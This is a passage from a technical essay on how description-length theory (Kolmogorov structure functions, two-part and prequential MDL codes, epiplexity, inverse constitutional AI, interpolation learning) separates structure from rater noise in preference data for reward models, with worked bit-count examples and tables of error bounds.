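Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the difference with a string xy in which y is random even to someone who knows x. One model, A, contains all strings of the same length that begin with x. A program can find A by keeping the first part of its input and listing every possible ending. A standard description B may have an equally short code, and a short program can find it too, by listing strings in order of discovery until xy turns up. But given a string too complex for the list, that program will never halt. Requiring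 the program to halt on every input can therefore exclude B while allowing A.

The repair has limits, because some strings have no strong model close to their best models. Vereshchagin and Shen's result implies that there are strings of 3,000 bits with a model of 1,000 bits that leaves 1,000 bits of noise, while every strong model misses one of those figures by about 1,000 bits. This holds even if the program that finds the model is allowed to be 1,000 bits long. The repair works as intended for other strings. A theorem by Milovanov, which the survey includes, gives strings with a strong model at the corner of the curve where no simply generated standard description is strong.

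Requiring strength also does nothing to prevent underfitting, although it removes complicated models full of irrelevant information. The 50-bit program that lists every sequence within the time limit can ignore the labels. It then halts on every input and produces the same set each time, so its output is a strong model for any data in the set, even though this simple model contains hardly any information.

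### Are rater labels too ordinary for the theory?

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that we should expect this uninformative result for all data from the physical world. He shows that if knowing which programs halt would hardly shorten the description of x, then x has a sufficient statistic whose complexity is roughly the logarithm of K(x), plus the small amount of information x has about halting. The curve therefore reaches the diagonal almost at once and follows it from there.

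Epstein connects this to physical data through Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate. According to the postulate, a sequence with a short mathematical definition shares very little information with any sequence that short instructions can locate in the physical world. The record of which programs halt has a short mathematical definition, so no file that anyone can find should contain much information about it. Epstein concludes that the strings with interesting structure functions are "purely mathematical constructions".

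If the argument applied to preference data, 1,000 labels would have a sophistication of about 10 bits plus a constant, and a million labels about 20 bits plus a constant. Labels from careful raters with a rich set of values would have about the same sophistication as labels chosen by coin toss, and everything that distinguishes the two sets would count as noise.

This is hard to avoid by doubting the postulate, because Vereshchagin and Shen prove a similar result without it. They show that a program with access to random bits has at most about a 2^(−s) chance of producing a string with no sufficient statistic simpler than s bits, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the string's length. They leave open whether such strings occur in the "real world", calling the question philosophical. But anyone who claimed that raters' labels are such strings would have to suppose that the labels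 contain a lot of information about which programs halt. Even if they did, that information wouldn't help us find out what the raters value.

A better answer is to limit the models. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the link between short codes and good fit still holds if we allow only sets from a chosen family, as long as a program can enumerate the family and its sets can be divided efficiently into smaller sets from the same family. Epstein accepts that a restricted structure function might distinguish good models from bad ones. He still objects that the existing proofs that restricted curves can take any shape also construct strings with a lot of information about halting. That matters less for preference data, which don't need curves of every shape. If each allowed model is a set of label sequences that depart from a listed rule a fixed number of times, the curve in the running example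 drops at 70 bits, and the labels don't need to contain much information about halting.

Restricting a model class also makes it possible for the class to fail. Epstein gives the example of Markov chains, which predict each symbol from the few before it. A short program can print the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), but no Markov chain will compress this sequence well, because in the long run its blocks of digits are as evenly mixed as coin tosses. Epstein considers the possibility of failure an advantage. The class of all finite sets provides a near-optimal model for any ordinary string, so it can't be wrong about one, and he compares it to astrology in that respect. His thesis is that a division into model and noise "requires substantial limitations on the group of models under consideration", and on how we encode them.

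### When a regularity costs only tens of bits

Changing the language changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. According to an excerpt from the American Academy of Actuaries, the language matters significantly only for relatively small pieces of data. In the running example, however, a translator of a few hundred bits would be longer than the rule. The rule saves 184 bits, not counting the bits needed to state it, so it shortens the code only in languages that can state it in fewer than 184 bits. A language with a built-in word for "useful advice" might state the rule in 60 bits, while one that had to build the idea from letters and spaces would need far more than 184.

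More data helps with rules that apply throughout the dataset. With 100,000 labels at the same noise rate, the rule could take nearly 19,000 bits to state and still shorten the total description. But even a large dataset can contain little evidence about a particular regularity. If one rater who follows a personal rule contributed 200 of the 100,000 labels, stating that rule can save at most about 200 bits, however many labels other people supply. Similarly, the savings from stating a value that affects only questions about funerals are limited by the number of labels on those questions. Whether such a pattern belongs to the model may still depend on the language, and the theory does not identify a right one.

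A preference for short rules can also favor different rules in different languages. "Choose the longer answer" is short in almost any programming language because it only requires counting characters. "Choose the answer that would help this person" is short in English because English speakers already share the concept of help. To compare the two rules fairly, a developer has to decide how much of that shared understanding to assume without counting it toward a rule's length.

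### What a program can find out

Even after the developer settles on a language and a slack, most of the quantities in the theory can't be computed, though a program can approach some of them from one side.

| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Number of members in a set it can list | Compute it exactly |
| K(x) | Approach it from above |
| Length of the shortest two-part code | Approach it from above |
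| Structure function at a given limit | Approach it from above |
| Randomness deficiency of x in a given set | Approach it from below |
| Smallest deficiency among all sets within a limit | Approach it from neither side |

The sophistication depends on where the structure function meets the diagonal set by K(x). A better estimate of K(x) can rule out a model that seemed sufficient, and a better estimate of the structure function can show that a simpler model is sufficient, so an estimate of the sophistication can rise or fall.

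The minimum description length (MDL) rule chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part code. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) shows that progress toward that code can even make the fit worse. The paper compares the search to a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by shape creates order, but most of that order has to be undone later.

A small drop in code length doesn't guarantee a better fit, because a search may have found a good model without finding its shortest description. Suppose K(x) is 900 bits, and the best set can be described in 100 bits and leaves 800 bits of noise. If the search has only found a 200-bit description of that set, the total code length is 1,000 bits. The search then finds another set, with a description of 120 bits and 860 bits of noise, and switches to it because the total is only 980. If that description is already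 the shortest and a short program can compute the set from x, the randomness deficiency rises from about 0 to about 80 bits, which means the fit is worse. Adriaans and Vitányi find the same effect when a program learns simple automata from examples, using a code whose length it can compute. A sufficiently large drop in code length does guarantee a better fit.

### What is left for preference data

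A usable division has to start from a stated list of possible rules and a stated number of bits for describing each one. The developer can then compute every code length and check whether the result changes when those numbers or the slack change. A general preference that shortens the code by thousands of bits should still count as structure after most such changes. A habit that saves five bits probably won't, and the developer has no objective reason to call it either structure or noise.

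The list also determines what can count as a regularity. If it includes answer length but cannot express whether advice is useful, a real preference for useful advice will appear as a preference for length with many scattered exceptions. Extending the list may reveal a pattern in those exceptions, and a shorter code that uses the pattern is solid evidence that the pattern exists in the labels. Randomness deficiency can be approximated only from below, so a program may discover that apparently random errors follow a rule, but no program can confirm in general that they don't.

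## Can the division be estimated for real preference data?

No program can find the shortest description of every file of labels, but many programs can find a fairly short one. A practical estimate therefore replaces the shortest program with a method that can be computed, such as a neural network in training, a file compressor, or a language model with a list of written rules. The choice of method determines what can count as structure, because any pattern the method can't use is counted as noise.

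### A code built from predictions

The first part of a two-part code for a neural network describes the network's parameters. There may be billions of them, and someone has to decide how precisely to write each one down. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this decision affects the trade-off between the model and the data. A prequential code (from "predictive sequential") avoids the problem by never describing the model.

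*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the code with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both start with the same network, training procedure, prompts and answers, but only Alice has the labels. The network gives the first label a probability p, and Alice sends that label using −log p bits, so less probable labels take more bits. Both then train their copies of the network on the label and go on to the next comparison. By the end, Bob has every label and a trained network identical to Alice's. The message's length is the sum of the losses, each measured before the network trained on that label.

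Take the rater who picks the left-hand answer in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and suppose the learner only counts. After n labels, of which k were L, it gives the next L a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first label costs 1 bit. If it is an L, a second L costs 0.58 bits and a third 0.42, while an R after three L's costs 2.32. Over all 1,000 labels the cost is

log 1001 + log C(1000, 800) ≈ 727 bits,

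in whatever order the labels come. That is also the length of the two-part code for this rater. Alice never sends the number 800, but she pays for it through early predictions that are worse than the later ones.

Donoway and colleagues separate what the network learned from the remaining noise by subtracting the bits that the trained network would need for the same number of new labels from the length of the message. They call the difference the excess description length. For the rule with 250 exceptions, suppose (with invented figures) that a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 300 labels, while it is guessing, 0.9 bits for each of the next 200, while it learns the rule, and 0.81 bits for each of the last 500, which is as good as the rule allows. The message takes 300 + 180 + 405 = 885 bits. A thousand new labels would take 810, so the network has learned about 75 bits, close to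 the 70-bit model of the two-part code.

The subtraction has to use new labels. A network that had memorised its training labels could reproduce them with almost no extra bits, and the raters' mistakes would seem to be part of what it had learned. Memorised mistakes don't help it predict the labels of new comparisons, so the excess stays near zero when the labels are random. It can turn negative if memorising makes the network's predictions worse.

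The code length doesn't include the starting network, since Bob already has it. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model already encodes some information about useful advice before training on any labels, so it may need few bits to learn a rule about useful advice. The choice of starting network thus replaces the arbitrary choice of programming language. Any bias the network already leans toward also takes few bits to learn.

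The estimate is imprecise for small datasets. At a noise rate of 25 per cent, a label takes 0.4 bits to encode if it follows the rule and 2 bits if it doesn't, so chance alone moves the total for 1,000 labels by about 22 bits (one standard deviation). A test set of the same size adds an independent error of about 22 bits. The 75 bits in the example therefore have an error of about 30 bits, and a habit that shortens the encoding by only five bits would be undetectable.

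### Structure for an observer with a limited budget

The quantity in the prequential example depends on one network and one training run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a more general one by putting a time limit on the two-part code. They consider only programs that can do two things within T steps: compute the probability of any possible dataset, and draw a random dataset with those probabilities. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

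|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets X that the source might produce. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(X), the structural information that an observer with this budget can extract. The other term, E[log 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which is the part the observer can't predict. A conditional version takes the inputs as given and describes only the labels, as preference data require.

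Unlike Kolmogorov's approach, this definition needs a source to average over. But its time limit rules out the 50-bit model built with Bloem and colleagues' trick, which allowed any sequence that a program of up to 876 bits could print. To compute the probability of a given file of labels, such a model would have to try up to about 2^876 programs, which no realistic time limit would allow.

The limit also changes what counts as random. A rater could choose left or right by encrypting the number of each comparison with a secret key. The labels would then have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the cipher and the key are a short description of them all. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. No reward model could therefore distinguish this rater from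 one who tosses a coin.

Less exotic patterns can also be noise to a small reward model and structure to a larger one. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about tax, and choose the answer with the correct sum 90 per cent of the time. Correct answers tend to show their working, so the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time. A small model that can't do the sums can only use length to predict the winner. Its error rate η is 40 per cent, and the labels take about 9,710 bits. A larger model that can check the sums has an η of 10 per cent, and the labels take about 4,690 bits. The difference of about 5,000 bits is noise to the small model, but structure to the larger one if the checking procedure takes fewer than 5,000 bits to state. A developer who used the small model to find rater errors would flag cases where a careful rater chose a shorter, correct answer.

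### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks. For each computing budget, they vary the network's size and the amount of training data, and keep the combination with the shortest total code.

Their simpler estimate of a network's description length is the area under its loss curve and above its final loss. This calculation gave the 75 bits in the example. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. Finzi and colleagues call the estimate heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't yield an upper bound, and there is no guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

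The stricter estimate, requential coding, uses a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on the real data, and the student trains on examples sampled from successive versions of the teacher. Sending one of these samples to someone who has a copy of the student takes a number of bits roughly equal to the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Once the two agree, further samples take almost no bits, however random they look, because any typical sample from the teacher will do. The total number of bits is the length of an actual code for the student, which leaves out the noise in the real data. The method takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve estimate and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two estimates ranked similar datasets in much the same order, though Finzi and colleagues warn that this need not always happen.

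One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can name any one of them. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, they soon predicted perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss didn't fall, so all the measured information was entropy. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling, and epiplexity was high.

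Rule 54 is too short to account for its high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues think that networks without enough compute to run all the steps learn the moving shapes that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. In a related experiment, a network that worked through intermediate steps did worse at first. Above a certain compute budget, its code suddenly became shorter and its epiplexity dropped, probably because it had found the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data, where more compute usually reveals more structure. Still, a reward model with limited compute may describe preference labels best with a set of shortcuts that is longer than the raters' rule and quite unlike it.

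Finzi and colleagues also found that the order of the data matters. They trained networks on chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. When the final position comes first, the network must work out the moves that led to it. This order gave higher entropy and epiplexity, except at small budgets. After further training, both kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

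On natural data, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, and more than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random.

None of these experiments used preference data. Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity measures structural information "irrespective of its content", and that what a network learns may or may not be relevant to a later task. In a set of raters' labels, a bias toward long answers would add to epiplexity just as a preference for correct ones would. Developers also can't easily train on the measure, because neither estimate provides a low-compute signal for each batch of training data, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out.

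### Removing noise with a file compressor

An older line of work analyzed a single dataset, as Kolmogorov did, but replaced K with the output length of an ordinary compression algorithm. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi randomly corrupted a clean object and tested whether the shortest code would recover the original.

Their models have the same form as the rule with 250 exceptions. A compressed candidate picture replaces the rule, and the exceptions are the pixels where the candidate and the noisy picture differ. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, searched for short codes over days or weeks.

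The method almost perfectly restored a black-and-white picture of a cross in which 377 of the 4,096 pixels had been inverted. The candidate with the shortest total code took 260 bits and differed from the original in 3 pixels. A simple filter that inverted any pixel differing from at least five of its eight neighbours left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

Text was harder. De Rooij and Vitányi made 68 random edits to a passage from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters as background. The shortest code corrected 26 of the errors, left 20 unchanged, replaced 22 with different errors and introduced 4 new ones, so 46 errors remained. Some of the wrong repairs were good English. For example, the edits had turned "learned" into "JeaFned", and the shortest code changed it to "yearned". That word fitted the damaged letters and took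 few bits to encode, and the compressor had no way of detecting that it was not Wilde's.

For a noisy greyscale picture of a mouse, the version selected by shortest code length was simpler than the best one available, and faint patches of the mouse remained in the discarded noise. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor, which was inefficient in general and needed more bits for curves than for rectangles. An imperfect compressor therefore errs systematically, tending to discard the structure it describes inefficiently.

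All these tests used noise that was random by design. If the 377 inverted pixels had formed a solid 13-by-29 rectangle, the compressor could have encoded it in very few bits and would have kept it as part of the picture. A shared bias in preference data is much more like that rectangle than like scattered pixels, because it is systematic.

### Preference data as a list of written rules

A language model, unlike a file compressor, can read two answers and judge which is more useful. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to compress preference data into written principles. The goal is to find a list of at most n principles that makes a language model's verdicts agree with as many of the raters' labels as possible. This closely resembles the structure function, but with a limit on the number of principles instead of the number of bits.

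Their algorithm shows a language model individual comparisons and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each one to the whole dataset. It then drops principles that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than a tenth of the data, and ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus incorrect ones. The cutoff of a tenth would remove a value that matters only for questions about funerals, even if raters held it reliably.

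The clearest test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, with every label reversed. GPT-4o's own judgments agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels. When it was given principles extracted from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66 per cent of the labels on 65 others. With 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement was 34 per cent without the principles and 61 per cent with them. Because GPT-4o's own preferences mostly disagreed with the reversed labels, the increase shows that the principles captured something about those labels.

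Findeis and colleagues also looked for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 per cent of the labels to which it applied in data from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 58 per cent in PRISM, a set of conversations on values and controversial topics. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 72 per cent in PRISM. The researchers stress that such principles only correlate with the labels, and that quite different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

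Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead look for differences between answers before looking at the labels. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small network has to rebuild each difference from an average of four of its 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature affects the raters' choices.

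The features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third must come from patterns that a short list of features misses. Some evidence also suggests that the features reflect raters' reasons. In one dataset where raters had explained their choices, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 per cent for the same number of inactive features.

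Many of the features are biases, and some are harmful. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points with length held constant, while refusing a request lowered it by 31, often because voters preferred an unsafe answer. In another dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The topic was irrelevant to the prompts, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to the environment, since most placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could easily learn the short rule "avoid sustainability" and apply it to questions about sustainability.

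The rules found depend on the method. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. They found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the strongest preference in Chatbot Arena, a dislike of refusals. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also derives criteria from individual comparisons and then compresses them, but here compressing means keeping the set of criteria whose meanings overlap least, whether or not that set gives the shortest code for the labels.

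A list of named qualities can also restrict what a reward model learns. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would more readily attribute the choice to Brown's small classes than to its place in the alphabet, but a standard reward model has no such prior sense of which differences are worth considering. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose 10 to 15 qualities for each kind of choice and fitted people's preferences using only those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, this predicted new choices better than using the same number of random dimensions. For answers from language models, though, the named qualities covered only 6 per cent of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines.

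### What a written rule costs and saves

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* writes the two-part code as L(H) + L(D|H). If H is a list of principles, L(H) is the number of bits needed to state them, and L(D|H) is the number needed to correct the labels they get wrong.

Findeis and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate how many bits a single principle saves. If a principle matches a share a of the labels it applies to, each of those labels takes −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) bits instead of 1. The table gives the resulting savings before subtracting the bits needed to state the principle.

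| Principle | Dataset | Labels to which it applies | Labels matched (%) | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a numbered list | AlpacaEval | 79 | 73 | 13 |
| Prefer a numbered list | Chatbot Arena | 2,327 | 62 | 103 |
| Prefer a numbered list | PRISM | 1,326 | 72 | 184 |
| Prefer the overly long answer | AlpacaEval | 521 | 52 | under 1 |
| Prefer the overly long answer | Chatbot Arena | 4,967 | 57 | 72 |
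| Prefer the overly long answer | PRISM | 7,258 | 58 | 125 |

The principle about lists is most accurate in AlpacaEval, but it saves only 13 bits there because it seldom applies. In PRISM it saves 184 bits, but whether including it shortens the total code depends on how we write it down. The words "provides a numbered list format" have 31 characters, which take 248 bits at the usual 8 bits each, so including the principle would make the code longer. If sender and receiver already share the list of 400 candidates, naming one takes only about 9 bits, and including the principle makes the code much shorter. The savings from the two principles can't be added together, since answers with lists are often long as well.

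Longer lists don't raise the share of matched labels very far. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted 30 principles with the method of Findeis and colleagues, using six sets of language models on each of three datasets. A language model that applied the principles matched 64.5 per cent of new labels on average. At that rate the list saves about 0.06 bits per label. If each principle takes 50 bits to state, the list shortens the total code only after about 24,000 labels. If the principles come from a shared pool of 400, choosing 30 takes about 150 bits, and 2,400 labels are enough. A code that also recorded how reliable each principle is could save more.

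Even 30 principles don't amount to a model, because they don't specify what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the principles on only 73 per cent of comparisons. Rewriting vague principles raised this to 78 per cent. Different language models also interpreted the principles differently. Two models applying the same principle to the same pair favoured the same answer 73 per cent of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time.

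The first part of the code therefore has to include whatever applies the list. Describing a language model in full would take billions of bits, so in practice sender and receiver must both already have it, as Alice and Bob both have the starting network. The list can then omit anything the model already favors, which adds no bits to the code. On AlpacaEval's original labels, GPT-4o's choices matched the raters' about as often without any principles as with them. A list extracted from those labels therefore shortens the code by almost nothing, and a bias that GPT-4o shares with the raters could shorten the code without appearing as a rule.

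## What happens when the simplest rule is fitted to mislabelled data?

In the example of a 60-bit rule with 250 random errors among 1,000 labels, the total description was the same length whether the errors were encoded as noise or as part of the model. The theory's tie-break was to choose the smaller model. Reward model training has no such tie-break. If the reward model ends up reproducing every label (interpolation), the 250 errors become part of the model and can affect its predictions on new comparisons.

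How much damage mislabelled examples do depends on how the model stores them. If the learner has to fit every label, a preference for short descriptions increases the damage.

### The shortest program that fits every label

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study a learner that outputs the shortest program that reproduces all m training labels. They call this MDL, but unlike the two-part code, it allows no exceptions. For preference data, the program would read a prompt with two answers and name the one the rater chose.

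Suppose that some program states the true rule, and that each label departs from it with probability η, whatever the comparison. As m grows, the share of new labels that the learner gets wrong approaches

2η(1 − η).

The true rule itself would get only η wrong. If the noise may depend on the comparison in any way at all, Manoj and Srebro prove that the error ends up no higher than

1 − 2^(−H(η)), where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η).

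H is the binary entropy, roughly the number of bits per label needed to record where the errors are. In this general case, η is the error rate of the best available rule.

| Error of the best rule (η) | Shortest fitting program, random noise | Upper bound, any noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.278 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.430 |
| 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.490 |

All these figures are below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. Learning theorists call such overfitting "tempered", meaning that the learner does worse than the best rule but better than guessing.

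The figures are limits for large m. With random noise, the gap from the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to √(η × rule length / m). For a 60-bit rule and an η of 25 per cent, this term is about 0.12 at 1,000 labels and 0.012 at 100,000. It must then be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

### Why the shorter correction does more harm

The two-part code identified the 250 errors by their positions in the file, which took 806 bits. A program that judges one comparison at a time can't use positions, so it has to recognise each mislabelled comparison by its content. If 20 bits are enough to tell one comparison from all the others, a plain list of the errors takes 5,000 bits. This list would do almost no harm, because new comparisons would hardly ever match an entry and the program would apply the rule to them.

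There is a much shorter way to fit the same labels. Take a pseudo-random function that reads a comparison and outputs "flip" a quarter of the time and "keep" otherwise. The probability that it flips exactly the 250 errors and keeps the other 750 labels is

0.25^250 × 0.75^750 ≈ 2^(−811).

A set of somewhat more than 2^811 such functions should therefore contain at least one that gets all 1,000 right, and naming it takes a little over 811 bits. The program applies the rule, then flips the verdict wherever the function marks a flip.

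This program has no record of which comparisons it was trained on, so it still flips a quarter of the rule's verdicts on new ones. It gets a new label wrong when the label follows the rule and the program flips the verdict (0.75 × 0.25), or when the label departs from the rule and the program keeps the verdict (0.25 × 0.75). Its error rate on new labels is therefore 0.375, as in the table.

Manoj and Srebro prove that a family of functions with the right properties exists, but they don't know an explicit one. Their program finds one by trying all possible families in order until one works. The instructions for this search have a fixed length, but its running time is doubly exponential.

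Could another program be just as short and do less harm? Manoj and Srebro prove that it couldn't, at least when the noise is random. Recording the errors already takes about mH(η) bits. If a program flipped fewer verdicts on new comparisons than on its training data, its flips would also give away which comparisons were in the training data, and that information takes extra bits. Their inequality implies that a program that departs from the true rule on a share q of new comparisons needs an average length of at least

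m × (−η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q)) bits.

For 1,000 labels and an η of 25 per cent, this is 811 bits if q is also 25 per cent, 944 bits if q is 10 per cent, 1,136 bits if q is 5 per cent and 1,672 bits if q is 1 per cent. Less harmful programs are longer, so a learner that minimises length rejects them.

The bound for arbitrary noise comes from a simpler counting argument. A program with error L on new labels fits m labels by chance with probability (1 − L)^m. We would have to go through about (1 − L)^(−m) such programs to find one that fits, so specifying it takes about −m log(1 − L) bits. The shortest program that fits the labels is only about mH(η) bits long, so L is at most 1 − 2^(−H(η)). Nobody knows whether any kind of noise raises this learner's error above 2η(1 − η).

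The error can be lower. Suppose raters label half the comparisons perfectly and toss a coin for the other half, which are all about tax law. The best rule then has an error rate η of 25 per cent, and so does the shortest fitting program, by a formula that Manoj and Srebro give for such cases. The program flips answers only on the tax questions, where no rule could do better than chance.

### Errors against the labels and against the rule

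These error rates count disagreements with new labels, which contain raters' mistakes of their own. A developer cares more about how often the program departs from the true rule. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, give the conversion for random noise:

departure from the rule = (error against labels − η) / (1 − 2η).

When η is 0.25, an error of 0.375 becomes 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.25. When η is 0.1, an error of 0.18 becomes 0.1. In general, 2η(1 − η) becomes η, so the program differs from the true rule as often as the raters did.

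Two raters who share a standard and make independent errors also disagree at a rate of 2η(1 − η), so the shortest fitting program behaves like one more rater from the same pool. The conversion assumes that errors are equally likely on every comparison, so it doesn't apply to the bound for arbitrary noise.

### Putting a price on the rule's length

A learner doesn't have to fit every label. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a learner that chooses the rule h with the smallest value of

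λ|h| + log C(m, k),

where |h| is the rule's length in bits and k is the number of labels it gets wrong. Setting λ to 1 gives the two-part code, apart from the few bits that state k. A larger λ makes long rules more expensive.

In the running example, the learner could choose the 60-bit rule with 250 exceptions, or the same rule with a pseudo-random correction and no exceptions, which takes about 871 bits if we ignore the fixed instructions for the search. At λ = 1 the scores are nearly equal, at 866 and 871. At λ = 2 they are 926 and 1,742, so the learner chooses the plain rule. At λ = 0.5 they are 836 and 436, so it memorises the errors.

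Zhu and Srebro calculate the worst error that a fixed λ can lead to as m grows, over all sources of data and all languages for describing rules, even when the good rule has a very short description. For λ up to 1 it is 1 − 2^(−H(η)/λ). For larger λ, their formula simplifies to the value of q between η and 0.5 that solves

−(λ − 1) log(q^s + (1 − q)^s) = H(η), with s = λ/(λ − 1).

| λ | Worst error, η = 0.10 | Worst error, η = 0.25 |
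|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.478 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.430 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.272 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.261 |

No fixed λ reduces the worst-case error to η. When λ is below 1, the fitted rule can do worse than a coin toss, and its worst-case error approaches 1 as λ approaches 0.

Manoj and Srebro's learner corresponds to λ = 0, yet its error never exceeds the bound for λ = 1, because its rules are programs in a general-purpose language. Such a language can always combine a good rule with a pseudo-random correction, so some program of moderate length fits the labels. In a language without such combinations, the shortest rule that fits may be very long and nearly always wrong on new comparisons.

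The error falls to η if λ grows with the number of labels, m, but more slowly than m/log m. A λ proportional to √m works for any language that can express the good rule, and the excess error then shrinks at about the rate of 1/√m. But at λ = √m, the 60-bit rule improves the score only after about 100,000 labels, compared with about 340 for the ordinary two-part code. Zhu and Srebro's best choice of λ, √(m/(|h| + log m)), would reduce the requirement to about 1,400 labels, but a developer would have to know the length of the good rule in advance.

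A very large λ causes underfitting. Zhu and Srebro's example has only two rules, and the worse one's description is about three bits shorter. The labels can contribute at most about m bits to the score. Once λ exceeds 10m, those three bits count for more than all the labels together, and the learner picks the worse rule however much data it has. It is unknown what happens when λ is between m/log m and 10m.

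### How a bad rule wins under the two-part code

Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* showed in 2004 that the ordinary two-part code can fail even with unlimited data. To put Zhu and Srebro's version of the construction in terms of raters, suppose a good rule matches 75 per cent of the labels. There is also an endless list of trivial features of the answers, each of which matches 60 per cent of the labels, independently of the others once the label is known.

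With 1,000 labels, a trivial feature has a probability of 0.6^1000, or about 2^(−737), of matching them all. The first one to do so will be roughly 2^737 places down the list, and naming it takes about 760 bits in an efficient code for whole numbers. The good rule with its exceptions takes about 810 bits. The two-part code therefore selects a trivial feature that will be wrong on 40 per cent of new labels. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both descriptions grow in proportion to the number of labels.

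Grünwald and Langford showed that the learner's error could reach H(η)/2. The gap between this error and η is largest when η is 20 per cent, where the error can be 36 per cent. Zhu and Srebro raised this figure to 39 per cent and proved that it can't go higher.

In one variant of Grünwald and Langford's construction, the good rule is the best possible one and errs only on hard comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of comparisons are hard and the labels contradict the good rule on a third of those, so η is 20 per cent overall. The bad rules are right on every easy comparison but random on the hard ones, so their error rate is 30 per cent. For 1,000 labels, listing the good rule's exceptions takes about 722 bits. Naming a bad rule that happens to match the labels on all 600 hard comparisons takes little more than 600 bits, so the shortest description uses the bad rule.

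The code uses too many bits for the good rule's exceptions here because it allows for exceptions anywhere, including on easy comparisons, where there are none. A code with a separate noise rate for hard comparisons would need only about 551 bits for the exceptions, and the good rule would then have the shortest total description. Preference data probably have this kind of uneven noise, since people who judge the same pairs again reverse slight preferences more often than strong ones.

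The construction needs an infinite list of rules and a language in which their descriptions lengthen slowly down the list. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes Grünwald and Langford's models as "quite artificial", but reports that Grünwald and van Ommen later found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. If the list of candidate models is finite, MDL is guaranteed to select the best one eventually, but it may still select very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

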